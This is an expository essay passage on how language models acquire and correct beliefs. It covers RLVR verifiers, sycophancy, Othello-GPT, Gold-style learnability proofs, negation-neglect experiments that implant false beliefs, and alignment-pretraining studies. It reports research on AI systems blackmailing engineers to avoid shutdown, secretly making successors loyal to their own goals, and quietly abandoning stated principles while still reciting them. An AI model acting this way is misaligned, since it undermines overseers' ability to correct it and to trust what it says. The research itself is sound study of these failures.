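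Like the output filters described earlier, this classifier checks the system as it runs, but it is not a rejection signal because the coding model's weights stay the same.

### Why a corrected model can still be uncorrectable

RLVR can meet all five conditions while it runs. For the Australian question, the answer key supplies the target, "Sydney" doesn't match it, the model didn't write the key, the zero reward is for that particular answer, and the update makes that answer less likely. How well the conditions hold depends on the verifier, since its tests may be incomplete or contain the same mistakes the model makes.

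When training ends, the developer disconnects the verifier. Reynolds therefore says that the training loop had corrective control over the model's outputs, and that the deployed model does not acquire it. A model that learned arithmetic against a checker holds the results of past checks in its weights, but it cannot carry out a new check, so it has no way to tell whether a new answer is correct. It still has more derivative answerability than before, and of a better kind than approval could give it, because the corrections were based on an independent standard.

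"Uncorrectable" describes the model on its own. A search engine, a code interpreter or a user with a good counterexample can provide a way to correct its errors during use. When a user does this, Reynolds credits the system with corrective control for that conversation only, because the weights stay the same for the next user. If the developer collects such objections and retrains the model on them, as Cursor does with its users' data, they can also correct the model after a delay. This view is close to Sutton's 2026 position, but does not include his earlier claim that text gives a model nothing to know.

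Reynolds applies the same scheme to sycophancy. What raters approve of is a fact about the raters, and a model can track it well. Suppose users insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia and raters prefer answers that agree. The reward model learns this preference and gives lower scores to answers that disagree, and the language model's weights change accordingly. All five conditions can hold when the target is approval. The model then tracks the wrong target accurately, and more feedback of the same sort would make it flatter users more precisely.

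Most of this is conceptual analysis, but Reynolds proposes experiments to test the parts that could be false. In one design, a model answers some medical questions that published guidelines settle and others that need a current measurement from the patient. Access to records should help mainly with the first group, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If records alone helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. Reynolds concedes that a simpler account, based on how much relevant information a system has, predicts the same pattern. The theory's five conditions are justified only if it predicts results better than the simpler account for combinations of tools and tasks that nobody has tried yet.

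### What sequences alone can teach: Othello-GPT

Sutton told Patel that mimicking people is not building a model of the world, because the people being mimicked are the ones who have the model. The best evidence against this as a general claim comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

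In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square a player can take. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and did not tell it which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

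The researchers then looked for a record of the board inside the network. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, identified the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. The researchers also altered the activity so that the probe would classify one square differently, and the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Judged against that board, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, while the old ones would have averaged 2.68. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network was evidently using its record of the board to predict moves.

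Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler code in which the network marks each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned the board layout, with accuracy of up to 99%.

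Nobody ever judged Othello-GPT's moves, and its training games contained no illegal ones. It learned the rules through influence alone, because the list of moves fixes the position of every disc, and because any probability it gave to an illegal move left less for the move that came next. Reynolds accepts this as a strong example of inherited constraint and uses it to mark the limit of such constraint. Othello is finite, and the record of a game contains everything needed to decide whether a move is legal, whereas last year's medical journals can't be used to work out a patient's temperature this morning. Even within Othello, if the players adopted a new rule tomorrow, Othello-GPT would keep predicting moves under the old one.

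The choice of training games also affects how well the model learns the rules. When Li and colleagues trained it on about 140,000 championship games, its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both versions with detours, which force a game off the path the model prefers. The version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the championship version failed at once. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games show only part of what the rules allow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a model learns only as much of the world's structure as it needs to predict its training data. Human writing is similarly selective, since people write down what they find worth saying.

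Even the models that play legally may represent less of the board than the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to produce the full board. It often got discs wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all it had been trained to do. The researchers also trained models on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and measured how consistently a model answered when two lists of moves led to the same position. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.703 out of 1 with prior training on Othello and 0.708 without it.

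The same researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. Sutton denies that language models can predict events, but this transformer was trained on records of events, not on what people said about them. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. Training had penalised errors in position, and a model could make those errors very small without using one law that held everywhere.

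## Proofs about learning from correct examples alone

Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal from lists that contained only legal moves. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied what can be learned from correct examples alone. They have proved that for some families of problems no learner can succeed this way, but that a learner can if it also gets examples labelled as wrong.

### Gold's problem

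In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of how a child might learn a language by hearing only correct sentences. In the model, a language is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the target. It sees members of the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each example the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target. Nobody tells it whether a guess is right, and it doesn't have to know when it has succeeded.

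If the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers, a learner that has seen 3, 1, 7 and 2 can rule out every set that stops before 7. The set {1, …, 7}, all the longer sets and the infinite set remain possible. No example can rule out the infinite set, because every natural number belongs to it. The learner can't confirm it either, because any finite run of examples also fits a finite candidate.

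No method of guessing works for every candidate set. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the general argument, which goes roughly like this for these sets. The learner sees the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses {1}, then sees 1 and 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on, with the next number added after each expected guess. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, it has failed to identify a finite set despite seeing every member. If it always makes the expected guess, it eventually sees every natural number but keeps changing its guess, so it never settles on the infinite set. For example, a learner that always guesses the smallest set that fits the examples will identify every finite set but not the infinite one.

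If the learner is told that 8 is not in the set, it can rule out the infinite set and every finite set that reaches 8. Seven candidates remain, and the smallest-set rule will find the right one. If examples labelled "yes" or "no" eventually cover every number, the learner will always end up right by guessing the infinite set until the first "no" and after that the run up to the largest "yes". Gold proved that labelled examples of this kind are enough for every countable family, meaning one whose sets can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

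Under the theorem, whether a family of sets can be learned depends on how the sets relate to one another. Johnson points out that the complexity of any one set is irrelevant, though people often take the theorem to be about complicated languages. A family with a single member is trivial to learn, however intricate that member is, and so is an infinite family in which no two sets overlap. The finite sets above are learnable on their own and become unlearnable only when the family also includes the infinite set.

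Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a family of sets is learnable from correct examples alone if and only if each set in it has a "tell-tale", a finite sample of its members that is not fully contained in any proper subset of it in the family. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates this result. Once the learner has seen a set's tell-tale, it can guess that set without the risk that the true set is a smaller one inside it. For example, the number 5 is a tell-tale for {1, …, 5}, but the infinite set has none, because any finite sample whose largest member is, say, 40 also fits inside {1, …, 40}.

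Facts about the world differ in the same way. If every candidate world gives Australia exactly one capital, the true sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" rules out all the worlds where the capital is Sydney, and nobody has to label "Sydney" as wrong. A list of unknown length is more like the number sets. True sentences naming books an author wrote don't rule out another, so they never contradict a plausible title that a model invents.

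### Detecting hallucinations is as hard as identification

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied Gold's framework to language models. They treat each candidate set as a possible world and its members as the statements that are true there. A hallucination is any output that is false in the actual world. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever hallucinates.

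They proved that a detector can do this from correct examples in exactly those countable families where identification is possible. One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that has identified the actual world can search all possible statements in order for one that the model produces and that world excludes.

The other half shows that a working detector would solve Gold's problem. A learner keeps a growing list of the candidates that fit the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some true statement, but not those that contain all the true statements and some false ones. The learner therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a language model, and the detector eventually flags those that contain something false. From some point on, the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and passes the detector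 is the correct one. Since nobody can solve Gold's problem for the number sets, nobody can build such a detector for them either.

If the detector also gets statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable family with a simple method. Each time a false statement arrives, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. If the model would, the detector declares that it hallucinates, and that verdict is final. Until then, the detector declares that the model doesn't hallucinate, a verdict that may change with the next label. A model that hallucinates is caught when one of its false statements comes up, and a truthful model is never flagged.

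This theorem supports only part of RLHF, though Karbasi and colleagues present it as theoretical support for the method. The labels in the theorem are correct and eventually cover every statement, while RLHF's raters compare a few answers and may prefer the false one. The theorem's labels also don't depend on what the learner produces. A list of common misconceptions, each marked false, would count as negative examples here, but training on it would shape the model without telling it that any of its own output was wrong. The theorem shows that a detector needs information about what is false, but leaves open whether that information has to come from judging the model's own output.

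Comparisons can carry much less information than labels. Li, Jiang and colleagues study pairs in which exactly one item belongs to the target, but the learner isn't told which. If the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on fit both candidates, however many the learner sees, while one correct example would identify the target. RLHF comparisons are more useful than these pairs because the rater says which answer is better.

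### Producing valid items is easier, at a price in breadth

A learner that can't identify the target set may still be able to produce new members of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but asked the learner to produce an unseen example rather than name the set. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable family of infinite sets. The algorithm gets only correct examples and no feedback on its outputs, yet after finitely many steps everything it produces is valid.

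This is possible, for example, if each of the number sets also contains all the negative whole numbers, which makes every candidate infinite. The learner still cannot identify the target, by the same argument as before. But it can output −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping any it has already seen, and all of these are valid whichever set is the target.

Most families have no such common core, so the general algorithm cannot rely on one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how it instead keeps a list of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and outputs a new item from the last candidate it has reached. After enough examples, the target stays on the list permanently. The last candidate is then either the target or contained in it, so the algorithm's outputs are valid even though it never identifies the target.

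The drawback is a narrower range of outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm begins by generating too broadly, which is a form of hallucination, and later keeps shrinking its range to avoid errors. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most families, a generator can't avoid both faults by eventually becoming able to produce every unseen member of the target and nothing else. Their proof covers a large class of generators, including those based on next-token prediction.

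The number sets show why. Suppose the largest example so far is 7. If the generator's range includes 8 but the target stops at 7, then 8 is a hallucination. If the range stops at 7 but the target is infinite, the generator omits infinitely many valid numbers. Correct examples can't settle whether the target stops at 7 or is infinite. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that, for every countable family, a generator given negative examples can have both validity and full breadth.

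A generator loses less breadth under a looser measure. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that for every countable family, a generator can cover at least half of the target, in a precise sense of density. No generator can guarantee more than half, because outputs that repeat examples don't count, and the examples may use up the rest. The measure counts everything the generator outputs over unlimited time, so a cautious generator can wait until 9 has appeared among the examples before outputting 8. At any given moment, it is still withholding numbers that may well be valid.

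### What feedback queries add

Queries come closer to a rejection signal than ready-made labels do, because the learner chooses what to ask about and can ask about its own output. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let the learner ask whether an item belongs to the target and always receive a truthful answer. They proved that if a learner can generate from any given family with a limited number of queries, it can also do so with none.

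In the proof, the learner answers its own questions. It assumes each answer is "no", and if the item it asked about later appears among the examples, it changes that answer to "yes" and restarts its calculation. With a limited number of questions, it can make only finitely many corrections, so eventually all its answers are right.

Unlimited queries do help, because the learner can ask about every possible item in turn and so build Gold's labelled list for itself. This lets it identify the target in any countable family. For some uncountable families, valid generation is possible only with unlimited queries. The answers have to come from outside the learner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress that their learner can check whether an item belongs to a particular candidate, but not whether it belongs to the target, because it doesn't know which candidate is the target. Other researchers have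 made a related point with a bound on the information in closed training loops.

A few queries can still greatly reduce the number of examples needed to guarantee correct generation. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, calculated this number for finite lists of candidates. For one simple class of languages, with two symbols and ten candidates, each recognised by a machine with at most five states, their formula gives 2^41 examples, or about 2.2 trillion. Each query can eliminate at least one candidate, and after five queries the figure falls to 2^21, or about 2.1 million. These are upper limits, so a learner may need fewer. Queries don't always help this much. They also constructed families in which no query eliminates more than one candidate, and the learner needs exponentially many examples until it has made enough queries to leave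 only one.

### How far the proofs reach

In the impossibility proofs, the learner has unlimited time and memory and, in their basic form, error-free examples. It still fails, so more computing power wouldn't help, and in that respect the idealisations make the results stronger.

But the proofs also require success for every candidate and every order of examples, and ordinary training can require less. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for examples drawn at random, though for a learner that knows nothing about how likely each example is. If a learner knows that 8 would normally come up once in ten draws, a thousand draws without it are strong evidence that 8 is not in the set. This may be part of why a model learned the rules of Othello better from random games than from championship games, since a move that never appears in random games is probably illegal.

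Real models also handle text of limited length, which makes the number of possible sets finite. Angluin's condition holds for every finite family, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply. In practice much of the difficulty remains, because learning can take arbitrarily long. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate sets, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. After a million strings of even length, the next may still have odd length, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough to decide between the two sets.

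A learner may also have too little memory to achieve a result that is possible in theory. In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) studied languages that a machine with at most s states can recognise. With a modest amount of memory, a learner can arrive at a set that contains only strings from the language and omits only some strings of at most 2s − 2 symbols (18 symbols for ten states). To get those short strings right as well, the learner needs memory that grows exponentially with s.

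The positive results depend much more on their idealisations. They show that learning succeeds once enough correct labels have arrived, but not how many are enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it would still work if some were wrong, although others have since run experiments with corrupted verdicts. Errors in the examples can also matter a lot. Bai and colleagues constructed uncountable families in which a single wrong example makes valid generation impossible. The damage is mild in Butoi and Cotterell's finite families, where each wrong example raises the number of examples needed by at most the number of candidates.

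So these theorems are useful for identifying questions that correct examples leave open, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained model will answer those questions incorrectly.

### Copying an expert and being corrected by one

The theory of imitation learning deals with error rates and tasks of limited length. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a position where none of the recordings start, so it may make another mistake, and then another.

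Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let e be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert gets into, and T the number of steps in the task, where each bad step loses at most one point. A learner that copies demonstrations can lose up to e × T² more points than the expert. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100 points, so a learner that is right 99% of the time on the recordings could still get every step of its own drive wrong.

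This can happen if the learner always gets the first step wrong and never recovers, even though it would get the other 99 steps right in the situations the expert would reach. If its mistakes are instead spread evenly across the steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. If it still never recovers after its first mistake, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert then labels each situation the learner got into with the correct action. The program adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. If the learner reaches an error rate of e in its own situations, the extra penalty is on the order of e × T, or about one point in the example.

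That figure assumes that recovering from a mistake brings a penalty of only about one point. If each recovery takes five steps, the limit is nearer five points. If recovery is impossible, as when the car goes off a cliff, the limit can rise back to 100. A 1% error rate may also be harder to reach at the edge of the road than in the middle of the lane.

The expert's labels are a rejection signal in the sense used here, because they apply to situations the learner's own actions led to, can contradict what it did, and change its weights toward the expert's choice. On-policy distillation works in much the same way, except that a teacher model replaces the expert and the situations are the student's own unfinished text.

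DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and knows what to do in situations a good driver would never get into. The e × T² bound allows for demonstrations that contain no recoveries, so including recoveries may be a less demanding alternative. An instructor who drifts on purpose and then steers back would show the learner what to do at the edge of the road, without having watched the learner drive.

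## Experiments with corrections written into the training text

A web page can state a mistake and add that it is false, much as a driving instructor can drift on purpose and steer back to demonstrate the correction. The theorems on labelled examples suggest that such corrections should help a lot, but they assume that the learner is told which part is the label. A language model is trained to predict the label like any other text. Training on "The following is false: the capital of Australia is Sydney" makes each word more probable given the words before it, including "Sydney".

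Such a page could make the model less likely to answer "Sydney", even though it is not a rejection signal. Researchers have tested whether such text has this effect.

### Warnings around a false story

For *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues invented six claims, including that the pop singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated thousands of varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was false and nobody should believe it.

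The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on the documents for each claim. They asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, in four formats. They call the share of answers that treated the claim as true the "belief rate".

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
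| The documents with warnings in its prompt, without fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four points. The model could understand them, since it rejected most of the claims when it had the same documents in its prompt. Putting a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Other labels didn't help either. A smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12% to over 97% when documents described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true.

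Sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" worked far better. The 7% in the table comes from documents saying that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. When the model answered freely, it denied that he was one, but it still tended to add "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him, because the denials had linked his name with dentistry. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

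Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Believe It or Not* that a disclaimer at the top of each document weakened the implanted belief only when the claim was egregious. Their models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

Written corrections can also fail to stop a model from learning bad behaviour. Mayne and colleagues took chats in which an assistant behaves badly and began each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B picked up the bad behaviour about as often as it did from the same chats without warnings, though not every model they tried did so. A developer who adds examples of misconduct to the training text may therefore be teaching the model to misbehave, even if the examples are clearly marked as forbidden.

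### Why the warnings do so little

The update rule for next-token prediction accounts for part of this. In a document with warnings, "Sheeran" is still the next word in the sentence about who won, so each update makes it more probable there. A denial within the sentence changes the words the model is trained to predict, so the same updates make a true statement more probable.

But the rule doesn't make the failure inevitable, because a model could learn to tell the false story only after a warning and answer correctly everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues tested whether this is possible, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on the documents with warnings and, at the same time, on 150 answers that denied the eruption. The model predicted the documents as well as one trained on them alone, and it rejected the claim in conversation. When the researchers removed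 the 150 answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose. They conclude that training is biased towards treating a claim as true, but they do not know where the bias comes from.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, suggests that the warning may have too few tokens compared with the story, and tries altering the gradient instead of the text. Small networks, called "goggles", change the gradient before it updates the model's weights. Penman trained them on other documents, so that learning a story through them would have the same effect as imitating a teacher that knew the story was fiction. In Penman's tests, a model trained on documents with warnings identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time, compared with about 91% for a model trained through the goggles on the same documents without warnings.

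So the information that a story is false can affect the model if it enters through the update. Someone still has to decide which documents are false, and nobody judges what the model writes, so this method also influences the model without rejecting anything it writes.

### Does the same thing happen in pretraining?

The most obvious objection to drawing wider conclusions from *Negation Neglect* is that models read a great deal of fiction in pretraining, yet they don't answer that Harry Potter is a real person. Mayne and colleagues reply that many web pages plainly describe him as a character in a series of books. When they trained a model on equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence, belief in the more outlandish claims fell to almost nothing. On this view, models learn such facts correctly in pretraining because direct statements of the truth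 are common, and warnings attached to false statements contribute little.

Other objections concern the method. The researchers used low-rank updates, which train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone, and these may change a model's answers without changing much of its deeper knowledge. Varying the size of the add-on made no real difference, but they have not repeated the test while training all the weights. Pretraining also uses more varied text than fine-tuning does, and often gentler updates. A model trained on thousands of labelled falsehoods during pretraining might learn what the labels mean. A small experiment of this kind had mixed or negative results, and nobody has reported one at the scale of pretraining. The finding is therefore solid for fine-tuning on many documents about one claim and uncertain for ordinary web text.

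Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because journals often leave the paper online and add a notice. In informal trials, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These trials prove little, because copies without the notice also circulate, but they suggest a limit on what Reynolds calls derivative answerability, which a model inherits from past corrections. A model inherits the correction when an editor replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra", but may not if the editor leaves "Sydney" in place and adds a note.

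### Training on the truth afterwards

A developer who finds a false belief in a model can also train it on the true statement. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used capital cities to test how far the effects of such a correction extend. They first trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models then favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

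The researchers also had the models play a game. A board shows eight cities, and a model that can't see the board answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. This small decision depends on the fact, but the model is never asked to name the capital. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements.

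Asking a model directly can also fail to reveal damage. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. When Tian and Rizoiu later trained models on the truth, the models' direct answers recovered but their decisions did not. So asking a model for the capital is a poor way to check that a correction has worked.

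Correcting the text before training worked better. In January 2020, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires they believed were lit deliberately. After training on the false posts, models said in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, mostly in reply to prompts that didn't mention arson. They did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

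### Pages that contradict each other

Most false statements on the web aren't labelled as false or paired with a correction. One page says Australia's capital is Canberra, another says it is Sydney, and the model learns from both. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours the truth in such cases. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

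The usual measure compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, which exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose half of all pages name Canberra and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong cities. A model that only copies these frequencies gives Canberra 50% and each wrong city 5%. Canberra wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov instead compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced. On this measure, a model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

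When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, versus 87.4% in the earlier one-to-one comparison. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the same data.

When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. The figures fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, also stayed close to 50%. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model preferred the false rule in 90% of comparisons.

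The paper's title refers to the idea that training favours truth because true statements fit together and so take less information to store. Krestnikov built two experiments to confirm this, but neither did, so he now presents compression only as the motivation for the work. One false rule did fare worse than the correct solution, which got 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The models were small and trained on artificial problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

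If the pattern holds more widely, mistakes partly cancel out when they are scattered but not when many writers share them. Typing errors that turn Canberra into a dozen different words would do little harm. But if many writers believed the capital was Sydney, the model would learn whichever of the two answers appeared more often in its training text.

### Text that somebody has already rejected

Developers sometimes train a model on text they know is wrong. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 19,000 mathematics solutions in which a reasoning model reached the wrong answer, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on these. The fine-tuned model scored 41.67% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, and 34.00% on the 2025 AIME. The version of the same model tuned to follow instructions scored 10.00% and 13.33%. Training on correct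 solutions to the same problems gave higher scores, 52.75% and 39.42%. The exact gain from the wrong solutions is uncertain because the paper describes fine-tuning the base version, and it doesn't report that version's scores.

Those 19,000 solutions had in effect been marked wrong against an answer key, but the result only determined which file they went into. Fine-tuning then made each solution more probable, token by token. The wrong answer takes up a few tokens at the end, and the model learned from the sound steps, checks and fresh attempts after an error in the long text before it.

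A model may learn a text even when a developer explicitly trains it to avoid that text. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) used DPO to train a small model, Pythia-160M, to make random passwords less likely after the word "regular", then trained it to produce most of those passwords after the word "reverse". The remaining passwords had appeared in training only as text to avoid, but after "reverse" they became 13% more likely than chance.

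To avoid a particular password, a model has to store information about it, and the later training made some of that information accessible. The effect was far too small to recover a password. It depended on freezing half of the network and holding back fewer than a quarter of the passwords. Roger supplied the passwords, so the result is weak evidence about reward-based penalties on a model's own writing. Roger expected long RLHF runs to have the same effect but did not test this.

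### Documents about well-behaved AI

If documents can easily give a model false beliefs, they might also give it good habits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Other models got documents in which the AI acts badly. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

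Without extra documents, the model chose the misaligned option in 45% of the scenarios that the documents covered. Documents about good conduct reduced this to 9%, and documents about bad conduct raised it to 51%. In scenarios that no document covered, documents about good conduct reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI helped less, reducing the rate in the covered scenarios to 31%. The documents about good conduct often mention the bad option too, but they avoid the problem that warnings have because the text the model learns to predict includes the good choice.

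The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. However, these tests used only multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and the later training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

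Anthropic has reported similar gains in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand.

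OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues, then gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training. On questions like those in the documents, good documents still helped, though less than in the original work. In ordinary chat, models trained on good and bad documents did about equally well, and on average both did better than a model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ overall. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good conduct later.

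Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, which had little to do with the conduct in the documents.

### When later training pulls the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which mattered. When the two later led to different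 choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect even without conflicting examples. When the researchers used GRPO in place of fine-tuning, and the model answered without reasoning first, the documents about the charter raised compliance with it by only 8 percentage points. The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model tested. The setting is simple, and the researchers ran most conditions only once,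 but they found the same sensitivity to conflicting examples in models of three sizes.

Text can thus give a model beliefs and a default way of acting without anyone judging its outputs. The default matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover, since developers can't rehearse every situation. But a few examples that point the other way can replace it, and the documents provide no way to detect the change. Questioning the model about its principles wouldn't reveal it either, since the clerk that chose the cheapest crew could still recite the charter. A developer would have to put the model in situations where the principle and the reward conflict and see how it acts. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their documents would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, and they regard the documents as an addition to good reinforcement learning.

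## Experiments that randomise, corrupt or split the reward

Reinforcement learning can correct a model only if the reward depends on whether the model's answers are right. To find out how strong that dependence has to be, researchers have changed the reward while keeping the rest of the training run the same. Some assigned rewards at random, some added errors to them, and some kept only the penalties for wrong answers.

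### How a judge's errors weaken the signal

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A coin flip accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so its J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A judge that accepts every answer has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0, so its J is also 0. A judge that is wrong more often than a coin flip has a negative J.

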